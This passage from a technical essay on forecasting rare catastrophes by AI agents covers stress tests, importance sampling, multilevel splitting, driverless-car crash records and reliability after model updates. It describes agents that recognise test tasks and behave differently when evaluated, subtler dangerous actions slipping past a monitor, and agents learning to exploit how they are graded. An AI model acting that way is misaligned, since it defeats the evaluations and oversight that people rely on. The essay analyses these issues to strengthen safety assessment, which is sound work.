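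The effect on the forecast depends on how recognition varies with stress. Suppose the agent in the last example recognises 90% of test tasks at every stress level and causes no catastrophes in those tasks. The three counts in the table fall to 16, 4 and 1. They still fit the same law perfectly, but the forecast is now one catastrophe every 100 days instead of every ten. The milder test doesn't reveal the error, because the agent recognises 90% of those tasks too.

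If the agent recognises more of the tasks as tests when stress rises, the forecast can instead be too high. Suppose it recognises 75% of the tasks at a fault rate of 40%, half at 20%, and none at 10% or below. The counts become 40, 20 and 10, so the catastrophe rate appears to be proportional to the fault rate instead of its square. The forecast for normal use is then ten catastrophes a day, which is 100 times too high. The check at a fault rate of 1% would reveal the error, because the fitted law predicts 100 catastrophes per million tasks and the test would produce about ten. The forecast could also be too high if the agent treats an obvious test as a game and takes risks it would otherwise avoid.

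Making tests more realistic reduces the problem. Developers can copy real tasks, insert faults at rates that real tools sometimes reach, and check whether another model can tell the test logs from deployment logs. Even if it can't, the agent might use clues that the other model misses. A more direct check is to compare how often an event occurs in the mildest test and in deployment, choosing one common enough to count in both, such as attempts to use a tool without permission. If the tools, tasks and permissions match but such attempts are ten times as common in deployment, a forecast of catastrophes based on the test could be too low by a factor of about ten or more.

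## Simulations that seek out failures and reweight them

An accelerated test needs a law that converts the failure rate under stress to the rate in normal use. A simulation doesn't need one if its designers know how many times more often it presents each dangerous situation than real life does. They can then make failures common and correct for this by dividing each failure by that factor when they count it. Researchers have shown that this works for simulated robots and cars, and have begun to try it on language models.

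### The cost of plain simulation

Suppose a developer simulates n independent tasks, each of which ends in catastrophe with probability p, and estimates p as the share that do. The standard deviation of that estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√[(1 − p)/(np)],

or about 1/√(np) when p is small. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 catastrophes, which means 100/p runs. For a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the figure for one in a billion at about 100 billion.

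The rule of three needs only 3/p runs, because it gives an upper limit instead of an estimate. To measure a rate of one catastrophe a year to within 10%, the developer of the hypothetical agent would have to simulate 36.5 billion tasks, which would cost $3.65 billion at ten cents each.

### Importance sampling

Let x stand for everything the simulator draws at random in one run, and let f(x) be its natural probability. Let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. Then

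p = Σ f(x) I(x).

Now choose a harsher distribution q, under which catastrophes are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ q(x) · [f(x)/q(x)] · I(x).

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q. To estimate it, the developer simulates n runs from q, gives each catastrophe a weight of f(x)/q(x), called the likelihood ratio, adds up the weights and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly p, provided q can produce every catastrophic run that could occur naturally.

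Suppose one natural task in 10,000 involves an out-of-date backup, and the agent destroys data in 1% of such tasks. If the agent has no other weakness, p is one in a million. The developer builds a simulator that gives half its tasks an out-of-date backup and draws the other half from the natural mix. In 20,000 runs, about 100 end in catastrophe, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is one in a million, and its relative error is 10%. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs to get the same relative error.

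Now suppose the agent has a second weakness, which the developer doesn't know about. One natural task in 1,000 contains an ambiguous request, and the agent destroys data in 1% of those too.

| Situation | Share of natural tasks | Share of simulated tasks | Weight of each catastrophe | Catastrophes expected in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date backup | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Ambiguous request | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2 | 0.1 |

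The true rate is now 11 in a million, but nine in ten batches of 20,000 runs contain no catastrophe of the second kind. The developer then gets the same estimate as before, one in a million with an apparent error of 10%. In most of the remaining batches, a single catastrophe with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The average over all batches is correct, but a developer who runs only one batch will probably expect the deployed agent to last a day on average, when it will last about two hours.

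Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows where the error comes from. The relative variance of the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of simulated runs that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the simulator covers the different ways of failing. It is zero when every failure has the same weight. In the example, χ² is zero with one weakness and about 830 with two. The developer would need about 17 million runs for a true error of 10%, nearly twice as many as plain simulation. A batch that misses the second weakness gives no sign of this, because all the weights in it are equal. Yang and colleagues warn that well-behaved weights cannot certify that a simulation has covered failures it never sampled.

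Drawing half of the tasks from the natural mix at least keeps every weight at or below 2. Without that half, ambiguous requests would never appear, and the estimate would stay at one in a million no matter how many runs the developer added.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the natural probabilities alone and spends more of the runs on those that are getting closer to failure. The developer chooses a series of milestones, F₁ to Fₘ, through which every catastrophe must pass in order, with Fₘ as the catastrophe itself. Then

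p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

For an agent that wipes a database, the milestones might be obtaining an administrator's password, opening the live database and turning off its backups. The developer starts N runs, saves the state of each one that reaches the first milestone, and discards the rest. The developer then copies the saved runs until there are N again, and each copy continues towards the second milestone with fresh random choices.

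If p is one in a million, it can be split into six stages with a probability of one tenth each. With N runs per stage, the relative variance of each stage's estimate is 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N. If the stages are independent, the variances add up to about 54/N, so a relative error of 10% takes 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in all. For the hypothetical agent, measuring a rate of one catastrophe a year would take nine stages and about 64,000 runs, compared with 36.5 billion plain runs.

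Real savings are smaller because copies of the same run share a history, so their results tend to agree. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 20,000 runs per stage, which takes about 100,000 runs in total to estimate a probability of one in 100,000. Plain simulation would take ten million.

Engineers use a version called subset simulation to estimate how often structures fail. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains that they measure closeness to failure with a performance function, which falls to zero or below when the structure fails. A beam's spare strength is one example. The engineer then needs no special knowledge to set the milestones, and can keep the tenth of the runs that came closest to failure.

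The product formula is wrong if some catastrophes skip a milestone. Suppose one run in 100,000 wipes the database immediately, using a password the agent already had. The 5,400 first-stage runs have only about a 5% chance of including such a run, and the later stages would never produce one.

### Learning where an agent fails

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. Another controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over. Each episode started from a random condition, such as the shape of the track or the position of the joints.

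After about 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes, so there were too few failures to train a failure predictor on. Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on episodes from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker and failed more often. The predictor estimated the chance of failure from each starting condition.

To estimate the failure rate, researchers drew risky starting conditions more often and weighted the results to correct for this. It is best to sample each condition in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its chance of failure. If one condition leads to failure 1% of the time and an equally common one 0.01% of the time, the simulator should present the first ten times as often as the second, even though it leads to failure 100 times as often. Presenting the first more often than that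 would leave too few runs for the second.

They also used the predictor to find a single failure as quickly as possible, which is a simpler task. The table compares the number of episodes needed with and without the predictor. For the estimates, they aimed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
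| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Seeking out failures reduces the simulation needed to find a failure much more than the simulation needed to estimate the failure rate, because one weak spot is enough to find a failure, while a rate estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

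The predictor depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. That could easily happen with language models. A weak model might delete files by mistake but be unable to get past a permission check, while its successor might avoid that mistake but find a way past the check. Angell and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they use importance sampling from a deliberately less safe copy.

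### Why red-teaming does not give a rate

Red-teamers, who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, do the first of Uesato and colleagues' two jobs, finding failures. A prompt that makes an agent leak a password proves that the leak is possible, but such leaks could happen once per 1,000 ordinary tasks or once per trillion. An unsuccessful search doesn't put an upper limit on the rate either, unless someone knows how likely the search was to find each kind of failure.

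Reweighting can't turn a typical red-team result into a failure rate, because calculating the weight requires knowing both how often the prompt would occur naturally and how likely the red-teamer was to try it. People who invent attacks can seldom say how likely they were to try a particular prompt. That probability can be calculated for an automated attacker that draws prompts from a known distribution, but the prompt's natural frequency would still be unknown.

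Some users in deployment are also attackers, so the natural rate depends on how many attackers there are and how well they search. In SCARCE, Wang and colleagues assume that a stated fraction of a model's users are adversarial, then estimate the chance of a safety violation per turn of conversation. Simulation can't determine this fraction, and if attackers cause nearly all the violations, changing it from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 cuts the estimate by a factor of about 100.

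### Crashes in hostile traffic

The most thorough demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tests self-driving cars in a traffic simulator where the surrounding cars normally behave as they do in large records of real driving. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of the surrounding cars more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. To weight a crash, the method divides each manoeuvre's natural probability by its probability in the simulator, then multiplies these ratios together for all the manoeuvres in the run.

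Training the network was difficult because almost all driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues discarded the time steps when no crash was near and trained it only on the rest. For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

Crashes occurred in 3.2 of every 1,000 hostile tests on that highway, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate matched the natural one within the precision of the tests, both overall and for each type of crash. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. This is a 2,100-fold reduction, smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes carried unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

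One training method had the network learn from traffic that it controlled itself. The network made crashes more and more frequent during training, but the resulting simulator underestimated the crash rate, which is dangerous because it makes the vehicle seem safer than it is. Feng and colleagues could detect the error because they had also simulated 234 million tests in natural traffic. No such reference exists for an event that is too rare, or takes too much computation, to simulate directly.

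Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The researchers estimated that natural traffic would require more than 20 million tests on each track. These results are harder to check, since nobody can drive a real car through 20 million tests for comparison.

### Language models so far

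The work on language models is recent, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes it as at an early stage. This work measures how often a model writes a certain kind of text. Nobody appears to have published a reweighted estimate of how often an agent with real tools causes serious harm, although Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete databases as part of the motivation for their research.

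Yang and colleagues train a copy of a model to produce the rare event more often, while penalising it for departing from the original model's probabilities. They then sample from the copy and weight the results to correct for the remaining difference between the two models. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, mostly on events such as a particular word appearing within the next 10 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). These events are artificial, but their true probabilities can be calculated. For single words with probabilities below one in ten million, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including the computation needed to train the copy.

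The efficiency gain over plain sampling shrank when an event had several parts, as an agent's catastrophe often would. For three words in any order, the gain was 11-fold for the rarest combination, which had a probability of about four in a million. Plain sampling was more efficient for the four more common combinations.

Liu and colleagues used a form of splitting on unfinished answers. At intervals, they sorted the answers into groups, gave each group roughly the same number of continuations, and adjusted the weights so that each group kept its total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but its precision depends heavily on how the groups are formed. In one test, a small model trained on children's stories had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of continuing a story in a toxic way.

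| How the answers were grouped | Plain samples that one sample replaces |
|---|---|
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity | 2.2 |
| By toxicity throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

Toxicity alone was a poor guide, probably because a story's opening words rarely show how it will end. Even with the best grouping, estimates from 14,336 samples varied between repetitions by more than the probability being estimated.

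### Obstacles for open-ended agents

Importance sampling requires the natural probability of each event it makes more common. Feng and colleagues could take these probabilities from driving records, but there is no agreed distribution of the tasks people will give a general-purpose agent, or of the states their files will be in. If out-of-date backups are ten times as common as the developer assumed, that part of the estimate will be ten times too low, and more runs will make it more precise without correcting the error. Errors also multiply over a long episode. Overstating the natural probability of each of 20 events by 20% makes the episode's weight 38 times too large.

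The model's own choices are easier to reweight in one respect, because a developer with full access can calculate exactly how likely the model was to write each token. But an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in an episode, and the episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios between the original model and the altered, less safe copy at every token. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 5% per token, independently, the weights after 10,000 tokens typically vary by a factor of about 150 in either direction, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues can limit this by using the altered copy only for the start of an answer and then switching back to the original model. That helps with failures that begin early, but not with those that begin hours into a run.

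Splitting avoids these products, but it needs a measure of closeness to failure. Eshra and colleagues use increasingly severe behaviour as milestones, so they need a numerical score for severity. An agent either deleted important data or it didn't, and as Yang and colleagues point out, there is no natural score for how close it came. The ideal score would be the probability that the run will end in catastrophe, but calculating that at the start of a run is the original problem.

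A learned score can replace the ideal one if there are failures to learn from. SCARCE scores closeness to a jailbreak using the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, its estimates of the jailbreak rate were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Wang and colleagues needed labelled examples of jailbreaks to convert the score into a jailbreak rate, and developers have no such examples for a catastrophe that has never happened.

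An agent that only pays invoices would be a more promising place to start. Company records show how often invoices are duplicated or carry altered bank details, and the amount sent to the wrong account is a natural measure of severity. A developer could also use the same simulator to compare two versions of the agent, since an error in the assumed mix of invoices would affect both.

The estimate would still cover only the hazards in the simulator. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left out weather and other factors. When they call their method unbiased, they mean that it agrees with their simulation of natural traffic, which may differ from traffic on a real road. An agent's simulator might similarly leave out colleagues who act on the agent's mistaken emails. Suppose reweighting gives a rate of one catastrophe per 100 million tasks, with an error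 of 10%, but such colleagues turn one task in a million into a catastrophe. The hypothetical agent would then have its first catastrophe after about a day instead of 100 days. The developer would need about three million tasks without a catastrophe under real operating conditions to rule out an omitted hazard of that size.

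## Field records of systems that are repaired and retrained

Deployment exposes an agent to hazards that a simulator leaves out, and a popular agent does far more work in use than in any test. But developers repair and retrain agents while they are in use, so a year of records usually covers many versions. An analyst therefore has to estimate how repairs change the failure rate and decide how much weight to give old versions' records when assessing a new one.

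### Counting repeated failures

Survival analysis follows a system until its first failure. A repaired system returns to service and may fail again, and statisticians call such failures recurrent events. Let N(t) be the number of failures by exposure t and Λ(t) its expected value. The failure rate λ(t) is the slope of Λ(t).

The standard model is the non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which the rate can change with exposure. The number of failures between exposures s and t follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ(t) − Λ(s), and counts in separate stretches are independent. The chance of no failure between s and t is therefore

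exp(−[Λ(t) − Λ(s)]).

A common choice is a power law:

Λ(t) = ct^b,  λ(t) = cbt^(b−1).

If b is below 1, the failure rate falls as exposure accumulates, which engineers call reliability growth. If b is above 1, the rate rises. The exposure before the first failure follows a Weibull distribution with shape b. After each failure, the repaired system continues along the same failure-rate curve, whereas a new copy would start from the beginning.

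If n failures occur at exposures t₁ to tₙ and observation ends at exposure E, the maximum-likelihood estimate of b is

b = n / [ln(E/t₁) + … + ln(E/tₙ)].

Suppose an agent makes unauthorised deletions at its 10,000th, 40,000th and 90,000th tasks, its developer fixes the cause each time, and observation ends at 160,000 tasks. The estimate of b is 0.63. The current rate, bn/E, is one deletion per 84,000 tasks, compared with one per 53,000 over the whole record. The agent seems to be improving, but with only three failures the 95% interval for b is 0.13 to 1.5, so it could be getting worse.

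### Why debugging has diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. A reliability growth model estimated the mean time to the next failure at several points.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
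| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, total test time rose by a factor of 11.7, but the mean time to failure rose by only 3.6. These figures fit a power law with b close to 0.5. If that trend continued, each tenfold increase in the mean time to failure would take about 80 times as much testing, and reaching one million would take about 33 billion units of test time.

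Individual forecasts were also noisy. After the 110th failure, the model estimated a mean wait of 842, and the next ten failures averaged 707 apart. After the 120th, it estimated 896, and the next ten averaged 1,788 apart. Littlewood and Strigini recommend running several growth models on the same data and checking which have predicted well so far.

One explanation for the diminishing returns from removing faults is that some faults cause failures more often than others. Developers tend to find and remove the most frequent causes of failure early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A fleet of 1,000 copies would still encounter each of those faults about once every five years.

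Suppose a fault causes a catastrophe with probability r per task, and the developer removes it perfectly after the first catastrophe. The fault is still present after n tasks with probability about exp(−rn), so it adds about r × exp(−rn) to the expected catastrophe rate per task. This contribution is largest when r = 1/n, where it equals about 0.37/n. Faults with a much higher r have probably been removed already, and those with a much lower r add little to the rate.

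If the hypothetical agent started with ten such faults, its expected rate after n tasks would therefore be at most 3.7/n. This limit falls below one catastrophe a year after about 1.3 billion tasks, slightly more than the 1.1 billion in the failure-free test. In the worst case, about six of the ten faults would already have caused a catastrophe by then. Reliability growth works well for failures that a developer can tolerate and learn from, but it repairs a catastrophic fault only after the fault has caused harm, or at least a warning.

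Real repairs are also imperfect. Littlewood and Strigini note that most growth models either assume every fix works or average out short-term setbacks. They add that researchers had hardly studied fixes that introduce new faults.

### Extrapolating to very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli asked whether a growth model could show that a program meets the standard for life-critical systems. They used an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who measured the failure probability of six programs as they removed bugs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs before any repairs, 11% after one, 0.26% after two and 0.077% after five. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each repair cuts the failure probability by a factor of about four.

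Butler and Finelli extended the line to a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, assuming the program handles one input a minute. Reaching that rate would take about 17 repairs. Finding the last bug alone would take 22 billion test inputs on average, or 42 years at 1,000 times normal speed. Across all six programs, the estimates ranged from 19 to 66 years.

The growth model saves some testing, since finding all 17 bugs would take about 29 billion inputs, while a failure-free test of the required rate would take about 180 billion. But the saving depends on the line holding far beyond the data. The last three repairs give reason to doubt that it will, because each cut the failure probability by a factor of only about 1.5. If that slower pace continued, the program would need about 44 more repairs instead of 12.

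### Overdispersion in the disengagement records

Pan and colleagues applied a recurrent-event model to the 479 disengagements by four companies in California. For each company and month, they modelled the expected count as

miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where t is the month. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling.

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Field counts often vary more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. A month of bad weather or a new route can produce a cluster of failures, and 20 failures with a common cause are weaker evidence than 20 separate ones. Pan and colleagues measured overdispersion with a factor φ, which is about 1 for Poisson counts, and multiplied the standard errors by √φ. The intervals in the table use these larger standard errors.

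| Company | Disengagements | φ | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's apparent improvement would be a 40% fall over two years, which is borderline statistically significant with ordinary Poisson errors. After the correction, the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a rise of nearly 30%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response is to keep monitoring rather than report progress. A large count doesn't guarantee a clear trend, since Waymo had by far the most disengagements.

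Cruise and Pony AI still show an improvement after the correction, but its meaning is less certain. In many cases test drivers decide when to take over, so the disengagement rate can fall because the car drives better or because drivers trust it more. Pan and colleagues also point out that disengagement counts exclude dangerous behaviour in which nobody takes over. Counts of how often people interrupt an agent have the same weakness.

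### The current record of driverless cars

Crashes of driverless cars are a more direct measure. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

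| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The data are sufficient for a conclusion at all three levels. Even three serious crashes are informative, because human drivers would have had 58. If the human figure is right, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes is roughly 85% to 99%.

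The human figure is an estimate based on police reports for similar streets, adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that people don't report, but does not raise it for serious crashes. On the other hand, Waymo may undercount its own serious crashes, because it doesn't classify a crash as serious until it obtains a police report. Even nine serious crashes would be 84% below the human figure. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

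Waymo's summary groups deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give a separate death rate. At the US rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the distance Waymo has driven. If none of Waymo's crashes had been fatal, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. One fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.7, and two to 2.3. The national rate also covers motorways and rural roads, so it is only a rough comparison. Strigini (2021) notes that the 275 million fatality-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but this is still not enough to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

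The record is also thin in some places. Waymo (2026) calculated that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance its cars had driven in Atlanta up to March. Human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none, so a clean record there is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

The data also can't show whether serious crashes are becoming rarer. In an earlier update, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than expected over 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, a reduction of 92%. That also implies about three crashes, so the next 100 million miles apparently added none. Even if the crash rate had stayed the same, there would have been a 17% chance of no serious crashes over those miles.

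Analysts caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The system and its surroundings also keep changing. In the summer of 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston and began testing its sixth-generation driving system on a new type of car. The 271.3 million miles are relevant to these new conditions, but the same crash rates may not apply.

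### Does an update reset the failure-free clock?

One answer is to restart the count after every update. If the hypothetical agent's developer updates it weekly, each version does only seven million tasks. By the rule of three, a version with no catastrophes could still have a rate of up to 156 a year, even if earlier versions ran for years without one. Another answer is to count every task since the first deployment, which assumes that no update has raised the rate.

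Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, observes that existing guidelines for systems "proven in use" allow evidence from before a change but don't specify how much weight to give it. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* warns that reusing test cases biases the estimate for modified software, because the earlier results on those tests influenced the modifications. A developer who fixed an agent's failures on 100,000 tasks should expect it to pass them the second time, so a valid estimate needs fresh tasks drawn at random from real use.

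Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise. It finds the prior least favourable to a claim among those consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) start from the belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. The assessor expresses this belief as a confidence φ that X_B ≤ X_A, where X_A and X_B are the failure probabilities before and after the change.

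A longer record of failure-free operation for an old system can lower confidence in the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) discusses an example in which the old system's record at first raises confidence in the new system, but lowers it as the record grows beyond about 500 million demands without a failure.

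Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that an update does no harm, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the old version was excellent. The entire 5% chance of harm might fall within that 10%, since an excellent version is hard to improve and easy to damage. If so, once a long clean record shows that the old version was excellent, the chance that the update made it worse is 50%. The assessor's 95% estimate alone doesn't rule this out.

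Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid the problem with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. The assessor must be 95% confident that the update does no harm whatever the old version's failure rate was. Evidence about the old version then can't weaken belief in the update, and just after the change

confidence in the new version ≥ φ × confidence in the old version,

where both confidences refer to the same claimed failure rate.

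### An update to the hypothetical agent

Suppose the hypothetical agent has run for three years, or 1.1 billion tasks, without a catastrophe when its developer updates the model. The claim is that the agent causes fewer than one catastrophe a year, and the engineering goal is one a century. The assessor began with 90% confidence that each version would meet the goal, and the clean record has raised their confidence in the claim for the old version to 99.4%.

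If φ is 95%, confidence in the new version is at least 0.95 × 99.4%, or 94.5%, before it has done any work. Without the old record, confidence would start at 90%, and the new version would need about 240 million clean tasks, or eight months, to reach 94.5%. The three-year record of the old version is therefore equivalent to about eight months of clean operation by the new one.

More experience with the old version would help very little. As that experience grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches the value that the formula for a fixed system gives when φ, the confidence in the update, replaces the prior confidence in the system. Before the new version has done any work, that value is φ, so the old record alone can never raise confidence above 95%. Reaching 99% would take about 610 million clean tasks with the new version, compared with 880 million without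 the old record.

If the developer had instead updated the agent right after its 100,000-task test, the old record would have been too short to raise confidence in the new version above about 90%.

Frequent updates reduce the benefit. If ten updates occur with little operation between them, and the assumption holds for each, the guaranteed confidence falls to 0.95¹⁰ × 99.4%, or about 60%. Keeping it near 95% would require 99.5% confidence in every update. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave a full treatment of repeated changes to future work.

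### When is "no worse" a fair assumption?

The assumption is easiest to defend when a developer adds an independent check that can only block dangerous actions. The new system then fails only where the old one would also have failed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues allow for mistakes in such arguments by setting 1 − φ to the fraction of changes passing similar analysis that turned out to do harm.

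They contrast this with a replacement built by a better method. Even if systems built that way have usually been safer, this supports only the weaker assumption, because the replacement might not improve on an unusually good predecessor. Retraining a language model is closer to a replacement than to an added check, because it changes behaviour on many tasks at once and nobody can prove that the new model fails only where the old one did.

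An improved model can make the system more dangerous. Suppose the old model attempts 100 dangerous actions per million tasks and a monitor misses 1% of them, so one gets through. The new model attempts only 20, but they are subtler and the monitor misses 10%, so two get through. The deployed system would be twice as dangerous, even though tests of the model alone would show a fivefold improvement.

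It is also hard to estimate φ. Developers would need to know how many past updates raised the catastrophe rate, but they usually replace a version long before they can measure its catastrophe rate. In practice they have to estimate φ from milder failures, whose rate may not rise and fall with the rate of catastrophes.

Unchanged parts of the system are easier to assess. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, combine evidence from earlier operation with a prior belief that a design is free of faults. They find that the earlier evidence helps most when the system has run only briefly since the change. Such a belief could be reasonable for a payment gate that stays the same when the developer retrains the model behind it. But the gate's operating conditions change if the new model sends it different kinds of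 request.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Developers often release an update to a few users first. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes using safe operation at each scale of deployment to justify expanding further, while keeping the risk at each stage acceptable.

How fast a developer can expand depends on prior beliefs about the risk. If an observer starts from ignorance and wants a 95% chance of completing each stage without a catastrophe, each stage can be only one-nineteenth as long as all previous operation combined. Going from 100,000 tasks to a total of 365 million would then take 160 stages. The chance of completing them all without a catastrophe would still be only 1 in 3,650, the same as if the developer had expanded in a single step.

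Dividing the work into stages therefore doesn't by itself prevent a first catastrophe over a given number of tasks. It can if the developer notices a warning sign along the way, such as an unexpected rise in blocked actions, and stops or repairs the agent in time.

### Drift

An agent's failure rate can also change without an update because of drift, a gradual or sudden change in operating conditions. Customers bring new kinds of work, websites change, and attackers learn which tricks succeed. On the streets where Waymo operates, for example, human drivers' expected rate of serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Moving a fleet from one city to the other would change its exposure to danger even if the software stayed the same.

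Suppose payments made up 1% of the hypothetical agent's 1.1 billion clean tasks. For all tasks together, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one catastrophe a year. Only 11 million of those tasks were payments, so the limit for payments alone is 2.7 catastrophes per ten million payments. If payments grow to 20% of the work, or 200,000 a day, the three clean years would not rule out up to 20 catastrophes a year from payments.

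A developer can calculate this only if the logs separate different kinds of work. Salako and Muhammad give an example of a monitor's log that labels each decision with the software version and the driving conditions, such as a dry urban street by day at a certain speed. An agent's log could label the type of task in the same way. When the mix of tasks changes, the developer can then recombine the rates or limits for each type. This won't help with a type of task that has never occurred.

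Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring inputs as well as results. Regularly running a fixed set of test cases can reveal a change in the agent but not in what customers ask for. Comparing new requests with old ones can detect that change in demand, though it doesn't show whether the agent handles the new requests safely. With either method, a sensitive alarm will often be false, but making it less sensitive delays the warning.

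### Agents that never stop learning

Some agents change after every task, because they store what they have learned and use it next time. No version then lasts long enough to test. An analyst could treat older evidence as gradually losing its value, as a rough substitute for the Bayesian methods. If evidence loses 5% of its weight each week, and the agent does seven million tasks a week, the total weight can never exceed

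7 million / 0.05 = 140 million tasks.

Even after decades without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the catastrophe rate would be about eight a year. We could show a rate below one a year only if evidence lost no more than about 0.6% of its weight each week. Continual learning can therefore limit how low a rate we can establish from a catastrophe-free record, however long the record is.

Pan and colleagues propose that developers compare failure counts before and after each change an agent makes to itself. This can work for common failures, but small counts are easy to misread. Suppose an agent makes four unauthorised deletions in the ten million tasks before a change and one in the ten million after it. If the change had no effect, five deletions would still split at least this favourably 19% of the time. Pan and colleagues also warn that a higher task score after a change may only mean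 that the agent has learned to exploit how it is graded.

Updates may be a better unit of exposure than tasks. If one update in 1,000 introduces a fault that causes a catastrophe before anyone removes it, an agent updated daily will have its first catastrophe after about 1,000 days on average, even if all its other versions are perfect. Showing that harmful updates are rarer than that would take about 3,000 consecutive updates without such a fault, or more than eight years of daily updates. Updating weekly would lengthen the average time to the first catastrophe to about 19 years, if each weekly update were no riskier than a daily one.

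A developer can also keep part of the system fixed while the rest learns. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every action that affects the outside world at a separate gate, which the agent cannot disable or alter, and requiring a human to confirm important changes before an agent makes them to itself. The gate can then stay the same for years, so its record can accumulate while the model's record becomes less informative as the model changes. But the developer still has to keep testing the gate with requests from the current model.

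## Near misses and lesser failures

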